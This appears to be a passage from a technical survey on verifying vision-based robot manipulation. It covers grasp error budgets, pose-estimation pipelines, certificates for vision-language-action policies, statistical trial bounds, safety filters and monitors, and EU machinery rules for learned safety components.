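*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from sample runs and derives a probabilistic safety guarantee. It adds a check on the data to test whether the guarantee is still valid where the system will operate.

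### Where each method leaves the gap

| Work | Largest image | What the proof covers | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | 16×16, black and white | Avoiding one unsafe region for 20 steps | The camera sees two perfect lines and nothing else |
| Katz and colleagues | 8×16, grey | Staying on the runway and reaching its centre | The generator can draw every image the camera could take |
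| Cai and colleagues | About 3,000 values | Stopping before a collision | The same, with very little variation in appearance |
| Estornell and colleagues | 100×100, colour | Reachable states for several steps | The scene consists of flat parts that move in known ways |
| Hsieh and colleagues | 512×256, colour | Tracking error that never grows | The network obeys the contract on images nobody tested |

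*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes approximating perception as the practical approach, because exact tools can't handle realistic networks. For a pipeline like the bracket's, contracts seem the most useful of these approximations. They work with any kind of stage, and the assumption they leave unproved is about errors in millimetres, which an engineer can test with a measuring device. Using a generator leaves an assumption about which images exist, which is much harder to test.

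A contract also sets the error tolerance that the earlier proofs assumed. If the gripper must stay within 4 mm, its contract allows a measurement error of 4 mm at the edge of that range and more in the middle. Luo and Liu's method could then check whether the keypoint network stays within these limits on images in a neighbourhood around photographs taken at each offset. Images between those neighbourhoods would still have to be covered by testing.

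A run-time check can show that a move is safe whatever the network's error, if the program can compute every pose that could have produced the current image. Suppose the pipeline estimates an offset of 3 mm, so the controller plans to move the gripper back by 1.5 mm. If the image is consistent only with offsets between 2 and 4 mm, the gripper will end up between 0.5 and 2.5 mm from the target, and the move is safe. If the image is also consistent with an offset of −3 mm, the gripper could end up at −4.5 mm, so the program should hold the arm still.

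## What can be verified in robot manipulation

Robot manipulation is harder to verify than aircraft landing in most ways, because the tolerances are a few millimetres, the scene is crowded, and the task ends in contact with the object. Its advantage over landing is that the arm can stop and take another picture.

A literature search up to October 2026 found little formal verification in robot manipulation. It found none for networks that predict a grasp directly from an image, for pose estimators whose output guides a grasp, or for bin picking, in which a robot takes parts from a disordered pile, though such work may exist. The run-time certificates for point clouds and folding cartons check individual answers but prove nothing about a network in advance. For visuomotor policies, which are networks that turn camera images into arm movements, the search found one close attempt, but its final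 guarantee is statistical.

### How much error a grasp can absorb

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels looks down from 0.8 m at a part 60 mm wide. The part spans 45 pixels in the image.

| Error | Size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keypoints shifted sideways | 1 pixel | 1.3 mm sideways |
| Width of the part misjudged | 1 pixel | About 18 mm in distance |
| Rotation of the part | 10° | About 17 mm at a point 100 mm from the axis |
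| Rotation of the part | 3° | 5.2 mm at the same point |
| Camera's angle to the robot | 0.5° | 7.0 mm sideways |

Robotiq's 2F-85, a common two-finger gripper, opens to 85 mm, which leaves 12.5 mm on each side of the part. A one-pixel shift is harmless by itself, but a proof has to allow for all the errors acting in the same direction. One pixel of shift, 3° of rotation and 0.5° of camera misalignment add up to 13.5 mm at a point 100 mm from the axis, enough for a fingertip to land on the part instead of beside it. An 18 mm error in distance is worse still, because it can drive the fingers into the tray or close them above the part. This is one reason many picking systems add a depth sensor.

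Inserting the part requires much more precision than grasping it. A 16 mm pin in a hole made to the standard sliding fit H7/g6 has a total clearance of 0.006 to 0.035 mm. With this camera, 0.035 mm is less than a thirtieth of a pixel. Robots therefore use the camera only to bring the pin close enough to start the insertion, then finish by touch, using bevelled edges, flexible mounts and force sensors.

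The aircraft results give a rough idea of what current proofs could achieve for objects small enough to grasp, because shrinking a whole scene, including the distance to the camera, leaves the image unchanged. If the airliner is 40 m long, shrinking it to 60 mm turns a tolerance of 2°, 0.8 m and 4 m into 2°, 1.2 mm and 6 mm, which is about what a careful grasp needs. Luo and Liu's joint method proved that tolerance for about two thirds of the photographs, but proved half that tolerance for only 5%. The aircraft also stood on open tarmac, so these results don't cover objects in a pile.

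### What makes the scene hard to describe

In a bin of identical brackets, one bracket can hide a corner of the target while its own matching corner is visible a few pixels away. The heatmap for that corner then has two peaks, and a slight change in lighting can move the highest score from one bracket to the other. An input set that describes the clutter needs six numbers for the pose of each neighbouring bracket, so ten neighbours add 60 unknowns.

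The robot's own arm also blocks the view. This occlusion is easier to model because the joint sensors give the arm's position, so the engineer can draw the arm into the image or mask it out. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), which uses images to check a robot's planned movements, instead adds a front-facing camera to reduce the occlusion. Each extra camera adds another image to the input set that a formal proof must cover.

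The assumption that lighting only changes the colours of a fixed picture fails for metal and glass. Highlights on polished metal move with the part, and a glass vial shows a distorted view of whatever is behind it. Depth sensors are also less reliable on shiny and transparent materials. Many project a pattern of light and measure where it lands. Polished metal reflects the pattern away, leaving holes in the depth image, while clear plastic lets it through, so the sensor measures the distance to the tray behind the object. If the tray is 50 mm behind, the reading is wrong by 50 mm. A norm ball large enough to include that error would also include depth images of almost any shape.

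A pose proof is stated in the camera's coordinates, but the arm moves in its own. Hand-eye calibration estimates the transform between them, and its error adds to the errors the proof covers. *GraspFactory* (2025), which introduces a large grasp dataset, notes that calibration errors shift the estimated positions of objects and so affect the grasp. In the budget above, half a degree of calibration error contributes as much as five pixels of keypoint error.

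PnP needs a 3D model of the object, which nobody has for mixed parcels or household objects. A grasp detector doesn't estimate the pose, and instead predicts where to put the fingers, at what angle and how far apart. A mug has many good grasps, and dimmer light may harmlessly move the network's choice from the handle to the rim. A specification that allows only small changes in the output would count this as a failure. A better one would accept every grasp that works, but finding those grasps requires the object's shape, weight and friction, which are also missing for an unknown object.

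Contact makes the outcome itself jump. Suppose two narrow fingertips press on opposite, parallel faces of the bracket, with the gripper turned by an angle $\theta$ from the correct direction. The grip holds only if

$$\tan\theta \le \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. With $\mu = 0.2$, the grip holds at 11.3° and slips at 11.4°. A little oil that lowers $\mu$ to 0.15 cuts the limit to 8.5°.

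Some recent papers certify this part of the task without considering images. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) relates how far the hand's joints are from a planned grasp to force closure, the ability of the contacts to resist a push or twist from any direction. *FIRMGrasp* (2026) ranks grasps by a margin that allows for uncertain friction. In simulated lifts, the hand kept hold of the object in 25% of trials for the quarter of grasps with the smallest margin, compared with 88% for the quarter with the largest. These lifts test friction and finger placement, so a better pose estimate would not eliminate the failures.

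### Pipelines with a pose in the middle

A modular pipeline computes a pose before the arm moves, so an engineer can specify how accurate that pose must be. Liu's slides propose the requirement needed in practice, which is a bound on the pose error when the camera moves and the lighting changes. The methods for crops, keypoints and PnP are all steps towards such a bound.

However, even a perfect bound on pose error would not have covered the main cause of failed grasps in one real bin-picking system. In *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties*, Hagelskjær (2026) tested a robot arm that takes parts from a bin and inserts them. Pose estimation errors had little effect on grasp success. Grasps failed mainly because the arm disturbed neighbouring parts, which moved the target after the camera took its picture.

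Hagelskjær addresses this by having the robot look at the part again after the grasp. In one version, a second camera compares the outline of the part in the gripper with the expected outline, and the robot retries if they differ. In another, the robot puts the part down on an empty tray, where nothing can push it, and estimates its pose again. The original system succeeded in 89% of its insertions. With either check, it completed 40 insertions without a failure. With both checks and an extra view of the bin, it also needed fewer grasps, 1.91 per insertion instead of 2.5.

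The outline check may be the best place in this pipeline for a formal proof. The part hangs in front of a white backlight at a known position, so the image has none of the bin's clutter. The proof only needs to rule out accepting a bad grasp, because rejecting a good one just leads to a retry.

Some images don't determine the pose at all. One of Hagelskjær's test parts is a pulley whose rotation about its axis shows only in the position of a small clamp. If the clamp faces away from the camera, many rotations produce the same picture, and no network can be right about all of them. The system therefore computes a probability for each rotation, and if the result is too uncertain, it takes a second picture from another angle and multiplies the two sets of probabilities. For example, if one view favours an orientation over its mirror image by 70% to 30% and the other by 80% to 20%, the combined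 probability is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 90\%.$$

This assumes that the two views err independently, which may not be true if the same reflection is visible in both.

A specification for parts whose pose can be ambiguous in an image must accept either a correct pose or a report that the image is ambiguous. A pipeline that always reports ambiguity would satisfy this specification, so the engineer also has to measure how often the pipeline does so.

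### Policies that go straight from image to movement

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Diffusion policies start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a short sequence of movements. Both learn largely from recorded demonstrations, and often neither computes an object's pose. When there is no pose to check, a specification must state which movements are acceptable for each image, even though many movements can pick up the same bracket. A diffusion policy can also produce different movements from the same image, depending on the random numbers it starts from.

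The other obstacle to verifying VLAs is their size. OpenVLA, a publicly available model, has 7 billion parameters, almost 600 times as many as the ResNet-18 of Luo and colleagues, the largest keypoint network with published proofs. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) write in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that VLAs are far beyond what existing verifiers can handle.

Even a bound on a single movement would not be enough. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that mistakes tend to compound, because one slip can put the arm in a position that few demonstrations contain, which makes the next slip more likely. New camera images help the robot correct itself, but the demonstrations may not cover its new situation.

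*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proof. In its simulated robot, two ResNet-18 networks turn the images from two cameras into 1,024 features, which a linear layer compresses to 32 numbers. A small ReLU network converts these numbers, the state of the arm and a code for the task into ten movements. The proof starts from the 32 numbers, so it leaves out the ResNets. Huang and colleagues shifted one camera by up to 1 mm along each axis and rotated it by up to 1° about each axis, measured how much the 32 numbers changed, and chose a box that covers about 95% of the cases. They propagate this box through the small network as a zonotope, and during training they penalise the width of the resulting set of movements.

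The guarantee they report comes from conformal prediction, not the zonotope. For each of 200 starting positions, they drew one random camera shift and recorded the largest change in the commanded movement across 16 stored moments of the task. The second-largest of the 200 values is the 99% bound on that change for a new starting position and a new random shift. On a task of putting a bowl in a drawer, the median bound over three training runs was 0.191 with ordinary training, 0.138 with training against attacks, and 0.111 with the zonotope penalty. These figures are in the units of the robot's commands, so they don't translate directly into millimetres at the gripper.

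The zonotope bound is still loose. It was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change an attack could find, and over 500 times as wide for the other training methods. In the worst of the three runs, the box covered only 76% of the test cases.

A small bound shows that a policy is consistent, but not that it succeeds. The new training method gave a smaller bound on nine of ten tasks, but only three of its ten policies succeeded in at least 85% of trials. On a task with two coffee pots, the policy had a low bound of 0.084 but succeeded 14% of the time. On another task, success fell from 60% to 30%. The bound also compares commands given from the same state, so it doesn't cover the drift that builds up as the robot acts on altered commands.

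*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of size by treating the policy as a black box. It assumes that an attacker can put any pattern, such as a printed sticker, into one small region of the image. The program has a set of masks, at least one of which hides the whole region wherever it is. It computes a movement with one mask in place, then adds each of the masks in turn and accepts the movement only if all the new movements nearly agree with it. One of these comes from an image in which the pattern is hidden, so the accepted movement must be close to one that the pattern didn't influence. With 16 masks, a single decision can take 273 runs of the policy, although the program stops early when it can.

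"Close" here means close on average over all the numbers in the sequence. If the robot executes eight steps of seven numbers each, wrongly opening the gripper in one step changes the average by at most 1/56, which may be within the tolerance. To conclude from the certificate that the task succeeds, one must also make an assumption about how the policy performs with two masks in place.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) considers robots that choose from a short list of commands, such as opening the gripper or raising the arm, so a majority vote over noisy images makes sense. The certificate covers the choice of command, but not whether the gripper is in the right place when it closes.

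### Counting successes

Engineers can also run the robot and count how often it succeeds. Trials include everything the proofs leave out, such as glare, calibration errors, friction and neighbouring objects that move, and they work as well for a VLA as for a keypoint pipeline. If $n$ independent trials all succeed, the true success rate is at least $0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as in the simple test of the detector. The table applies this formula, and its equivalent for trials with failures, to published tests and two hypothetical ones.

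| Test | Successes | True rate is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Hagelskjær, each of two competition parts | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Hagelskjær, original system | 40 of 45 | 78% |
| *GraspFactory*, one part | 48 of 50 | 88% |
| Hagelskjær, with either check | 40 of 40 | 93% |
| Imaginary | 300 of 300 | 99% |
| Imaginary | 3,000 of 3,000 | 99.9% |

(Forty successes at a rate of 89% imply 45 attempts.) Ten successes in a row are still impressive for the competition parts, which come from the World Robot Summit. The average success rate there was 1.6% for the pulley and 10% for the other part, a drive shaft. In the tests of *GraspFactory*, both failures came from one of the five grasps. Repeated trials of the same grasp are probably not independent, which would make the 88% too optimistic.

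The bound applies only to the conditions of the trials, and it counts all failures equally. A success rate of 99.9% allows five dropped parts in 5,000 picks, which many factories could accept, but it would be far too low for avoiding a person's hand.

### Filters between the policy and the motors

A safety filter changes any command that would take the robot out of a set of safe states. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, describes filters based on control barrier functions. Such a function $h$ is positive or zero in the safe set, and in a simple version the filter enforces

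$$h(\mathbf{x}_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \gamma)\,h(\mathbf{x}_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

For example, let $h$ be the height of the gripper above the tray floor and $\gamma = 0.2$. If the gripper starts at 100 mm, the filter lets it descend to 80 mm, then 64, then 51, but never below zero, whatever the policy commands. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy works, so the policy can have any number of parameters.

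The filter depends on measuring $h$ correctly. If a camera supplies the height and reads 5 mm too high, the filter lets the gripper press 5 mm into the tray. If the height comes from the joint sensors and a floor measured in advance, the camera's errors don't matter. For more complicated requirements, engineers can derive $h$ from a learned estimate of how well a policy will do from each state, but this learned barrier needs its own proof.

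The survey also covers reachability checks on a planned path that account for the controller's tracking error. The robot starts to move only if every reachable state is safe.

Safety filters can make a task fail because they may push the arm somewhere the demonstrations never covered. The method in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) therefore brakes the arm along the path a diffusion policy has chosen instead of leaving that path, and it checks safety with reachability analysis. In simulation and in three real tasks with people, the paper reports up to 68% better task success than with filters that react to obstacles, such as barrier functions.

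Corsi and colleagues build a verifiable module into the policy. A large model processes the images and instructions and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The module, which has two layers of 32 neurons, combines these numbers with readings from simple sensors, such as laser distances, and chooses the command. The proof covers every possible list of numbers, so within the certified region of sensor readings, a hallucination in the large model can't cause an unsafe command. The certificate allows a small probability of error because it relies partly on sampling. Outside the certified region, a shield checks each command. The tests had no safety violations, but they involved robots that drive or walk to a target. Distance limits suit that task better than grasping, where the gripper has to touch the part.

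*To Do or Not to Do* (2026) addresses whether the robot should start at all. It looks for a region of states from which a learned policy achieves its highest success rate. The proof relies on Nagumo's condition, under which the robot can't leave the region if its motion everywhere on the boundary is directed inwards or along the boundary. The method was tested on a Franka arm. It finds the region using computer-generated views, so its guarantee presumably also depends on how realistic those views are.

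### Monitors and limits that don't rely on vision

A monitor checks the result and stops the robot or makes it try again. Examples include the in-hand outline check and stopping when a conformal pose set is too large. Monitors can catch problems that arise after the first picture, such as a part that slips in the gripper. Learned monitors can recognise failures that nobody has written a rule for. But if the monitor and the policy were trained on similar data, both may fail on the same unusual image.

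Limits on force, speed and workspace hold regardless of the camera image, because the controller measures joint positions and motor currents and stops the arm if a value goes out of range. Slowing the arm from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s reduces its kinetic energy by a factor of 16. For work beside people, Liu's slides state the requirement as a minimum distance between the robot and the person, which a laser scanner can measure without a camera.

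With such limits, the bracket-picking cell can be safe for people even if every pose estimate is wrong. The arm may miss the bracket, drop it or scratch it, but it can't strike anyone hard. These limits are not enough when the object itself is dangerous, because a slow, gentle arm can still spill acid or hold a blade towards somebody.

### What machinery rules ask of learned components

European law also distinguishes between components that perform a safety function and components that don't. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions" before the manufacturer can sell them. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and those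 that are software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety decisions. The regulation does not require a formal proof for any of these systems.

A keypoint network that locates the bracket for the arm probably falls outside the rule for safety functions if fences and force limits protect people. A network that stops the arm when it detects a hand in the tray performs a safety function. People could dispute whether "self-evolving" covers networks that stop learning before they are sold.

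Safety functions on industrial robots often have to meet performance level d of ISO 13849-1, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence through trials alone would take about 3 million hours, or 340 years, without a dangerous failure. This limit applies to random hardware faults. For software, the standard instead sets development rules, such as specifying what each part must do and testing it against that specification. An engineer can do this quickly for a speed limit, but nobody has a comparable specification of what a hand looks like in every image.
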